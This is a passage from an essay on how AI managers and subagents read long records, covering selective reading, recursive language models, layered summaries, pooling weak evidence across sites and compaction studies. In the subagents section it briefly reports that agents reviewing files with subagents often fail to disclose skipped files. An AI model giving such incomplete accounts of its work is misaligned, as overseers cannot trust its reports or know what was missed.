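Models can even score higher when they read selectively than when they read everything. Belcak and colleagues put long inputs into files and let the models choose which parts to open. Across seven sets of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1 to 31 points higher this way than when it received the whole input at once. Opus 4.5's results ranged from 0.4 points lower to 40 points higher. Some inputs exceeded Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window, which probably explains part of its largest gains.

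Bertsch and colleagues had found the opposite with game transcripts, where GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it searched than when it read everything. The two studies differ partly because Bertsch and colleagues used a weaker search method, and partly because they asked a different kind of question. To count every dice roll in an episode, a model must find dozens of separate moments that players describe in different words, and no single search will return them all.

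### Dividing the reading

When the answer depends on nearly every record, the manager can split the reading among subagents. It gives each subagent some of the records and an instruction, then reads only their reports, which leave out almost everything the subagents read. The manager may not know what is missing, especially since agents that review files with subagents' help often don't disclose that they skipped some files.

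Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, use a program to combine the answers, so that the main model does not have to read them all:

1. Software stores the whole text in a programming environment. The main model receives only basic facts about it, such as its length and a short extract from the beginning.
2. The main model writes code that looks at samples and splits the text into pieces.
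3. The code calls another model on each piece with a question, such as "Does this note describe a leak?"
4. The code stores the answers and combines them, for example by counting. The main model reads a short part of the output and can then write more code.

The method is recursive because the model that receives a piece can split it again in the same way. The table shows scores out of 100 for several methods with GPT-5 as the main model.

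| Method | Questions across 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | Totals from Oolong (131,000 tokens) | Finding pairs of entries (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with keyword retrieval | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
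| Recursive model, three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

In the pairs task, models had to list every pair of entries that met a condition. The text fitted easily into GPT-5's context window, but the model failed almost completely when it read the text directly and did much better when the work was divided. On questions across many documents, an ordinary coding agent that could search a file did slightly better than the recursive method. The comparison with compaction is not quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues used a much smaller model to write the summaries in order to save money. The pairs task also had only 20 questions.

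More levels of calls did not always help. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48 on Oolong's totals with one level but only 26 with two. It often made mistakes in its code, and these spread through the extra calls.

Like any way of splitting a text, the method loses connections between the pieces. The main model could, for example, write code to group shift notes by pump first, but only if it was already treating the pump as relevant.

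### The hierarchy returns

Many of a manager's questions have no numerical answer. To find out what went wrong in the shop this week, the lead agent needs written reports. Suppose 12,500 subagents each read one window of telemetry and return 500 tokens, or about 375 words. The reports total 6.25 million tokens, more than six times what the lead agent can take in at once, so the lead agent needs another layer of subagents to condense them.

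This hierarchy is flatter than a human one. A reader with a million-token window can take in 2,000 reports of 500 tokens each, so its span of control is 2,000. With 12,500 readers at the bottom, the formula for the number of levels gives three, including the bottom one. Human managers with spans of twelve would need five. The AI hierarchy would need a fourth level only if the raw data exceeded 4 trillion tokens, which a company with 1,000 services like the shop's would produce in about five weeks.

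The extra layer doesn't increase how much the lead agent can read. Seven second-level readers could cover all the reports, and each could send the lead agent about 140,000 tokens before its window was full. If the seven also wrote only 500 tokens each, the lead agent would read one token for every 3.6 million tokens of telemetry, instead of the one in 12,500 that its window allows.

### A fault spread across a hundred sites

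Dividing the reading can hide a problem even if every reader does its job well. Suppose a company has a hundred sites, and each expects one fault a week on average. One week, every site has two. If faults occur independently, the number at a site follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of two or more in an ordinary week is

1 − 2/e ≈ 26%.

About 26 sites would have that many faults in any normal week, so a reader at one site has no reason to mention them, and the lead agent receives a hundred reports that nothing unusual happened. Requiring sites to report whenever they have four or more faults would not help, because no site has reached four.

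Across all its sites, the company expected 100 faults and had 200. The standard deviation of a Poisson total is the square root of its mean, here 10, so the total is ten standard deviations too high to be believably explained by chance. Something the sites share, such as a bad batch of parts or a software update, has probably doubled the fault rate.

Each site holds a little of the evidence. Two faults are 4/e, or about 1.5, times as likely if the fault rate has doubled as if it has not, which is too weak to act on at one site. But if a hundred independent sites each see two faults, the ratios multiply to about 6 × 10¹⁶. If local readers discard their weak evidence as noise, the lead agent can't combine it.

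A simple total preserves the evidence of a problem spread across a hundred sites. If all the sites have the same underlying rate, the total is a sufficient statistic for that rate, so the separate counts would add nothing to the manager's estimate of it. Consistent with the data processing inequality, the total contains no information that wasn't already in the records, but it gives the manager knowledge that no local reader had. Aggregation can therefore create knowledge as well as destroy it, as the average did in the ten-site company by hiding a problem at one site.

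However, the manager has to count the right thing. If one site writes "pump noisy" and another "bearing hot", someone must first decide that these are the same kind of fault. A program that calls a model on each note can do this and keep thousands of counts, far more than any head office would attempt. Among 1,000 independent counts, about one a week will be three standard deviations too high by chance. The manager therefore needs a stricter threshold than it would for a single count, but a jump of ten standard deviations would still stand out.

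Dwarkesh Patel, whose central AI would learn partly through "explicit summaries", also sees a benefit in condensing. In a footnote, he suggests that AI systems may benefit from continuing to communicate in discrete tokens, because this bottleneck forces them to compress information into insight. The example of the hundred sites supports this as long as the compression keeps the counts, since reporting "nothing unusual" is no shorter than reporting the number two and is much less useful.

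The "world model" that Dorsey and Botha propose for Block would also be an aggregate. It would be useful because it is much smaller than the messages and code it comes from. If the AI updates it each night from the previous night's version, it becomes a chain of summaries like Liu's notes. Regularly rebuilding it from the original records would avoid much of the information loss in such a chain, but the company would have to pay for the AI to read those records again.

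### Going back to the originals

Summaries by AI systems still have advantages over a human reporting chain. When a supervisor's weekly report leaves something out, the detail may survive only in the supervisor's memory. An AI manager's subagents work from stored records, which the company can keep after the subagents finish.

The manager can also remake a summary from the same records when a new question comes up, such as the one about the night shift. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording which rule produced each summary, so that if the summary omits something important, engineers can change the rule and rebuild it from the same raw log.

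Several agents can read the same passage, which is rarely practical with human managers. If each reader misses a particular warning half the time, and the readings are independent, three readers will all miss it only one time in eight. Copies of one model share blind spots, so they would all miss it more often than that. But Cim and colleagues found that summaries of the same text vary, so a second summary may include what the first left out.

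These advantages matter only if something prompts the manager to go back to the source, and a good summary can make that less likely. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) counted how often a coding agent reopened files it had already read. Without compaction, it did so about 11 times per task. When the software deleted old results and left a visible gap, the agent reopened files about four to five more times. When a summary replaced the results, the increase was only 2.4, and the agent also opened slightly fewer new files. Nguyen and colleagues think the agent treats a plausible summary as sufficient, which makes it less likely to return to the source.

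A good summary would reduce the need to return, so these counts alone don't show that the agents were wrong to rely on it. But in a separate test with a limit of 16,000 tokens, a related model completed 61% of tasks using a method that kept short verbatim excerpts with gaps between them, compared with 55% using summaries. This suggests that the summaries sometimes misled the agent or left out something it needed.

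As *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, nobody can detect a summary's errors from the summary alone. The failing site could not be seen in the ten-site company's average. Because Zahn and Chana asked about twelve facts about drugs, Claude could report that it had lost them. The small model likewise scored 95% on service logs when answering questions that gave it something to search for.

An AI manager can reread a random sample of records without waiting until it suspects a problem. A small sample will often miss a rare fault, as happens when a website's traces are sampled. Even if the sample includes one relevant note, the manager would still have to recognise from that note alone that it should look for others.
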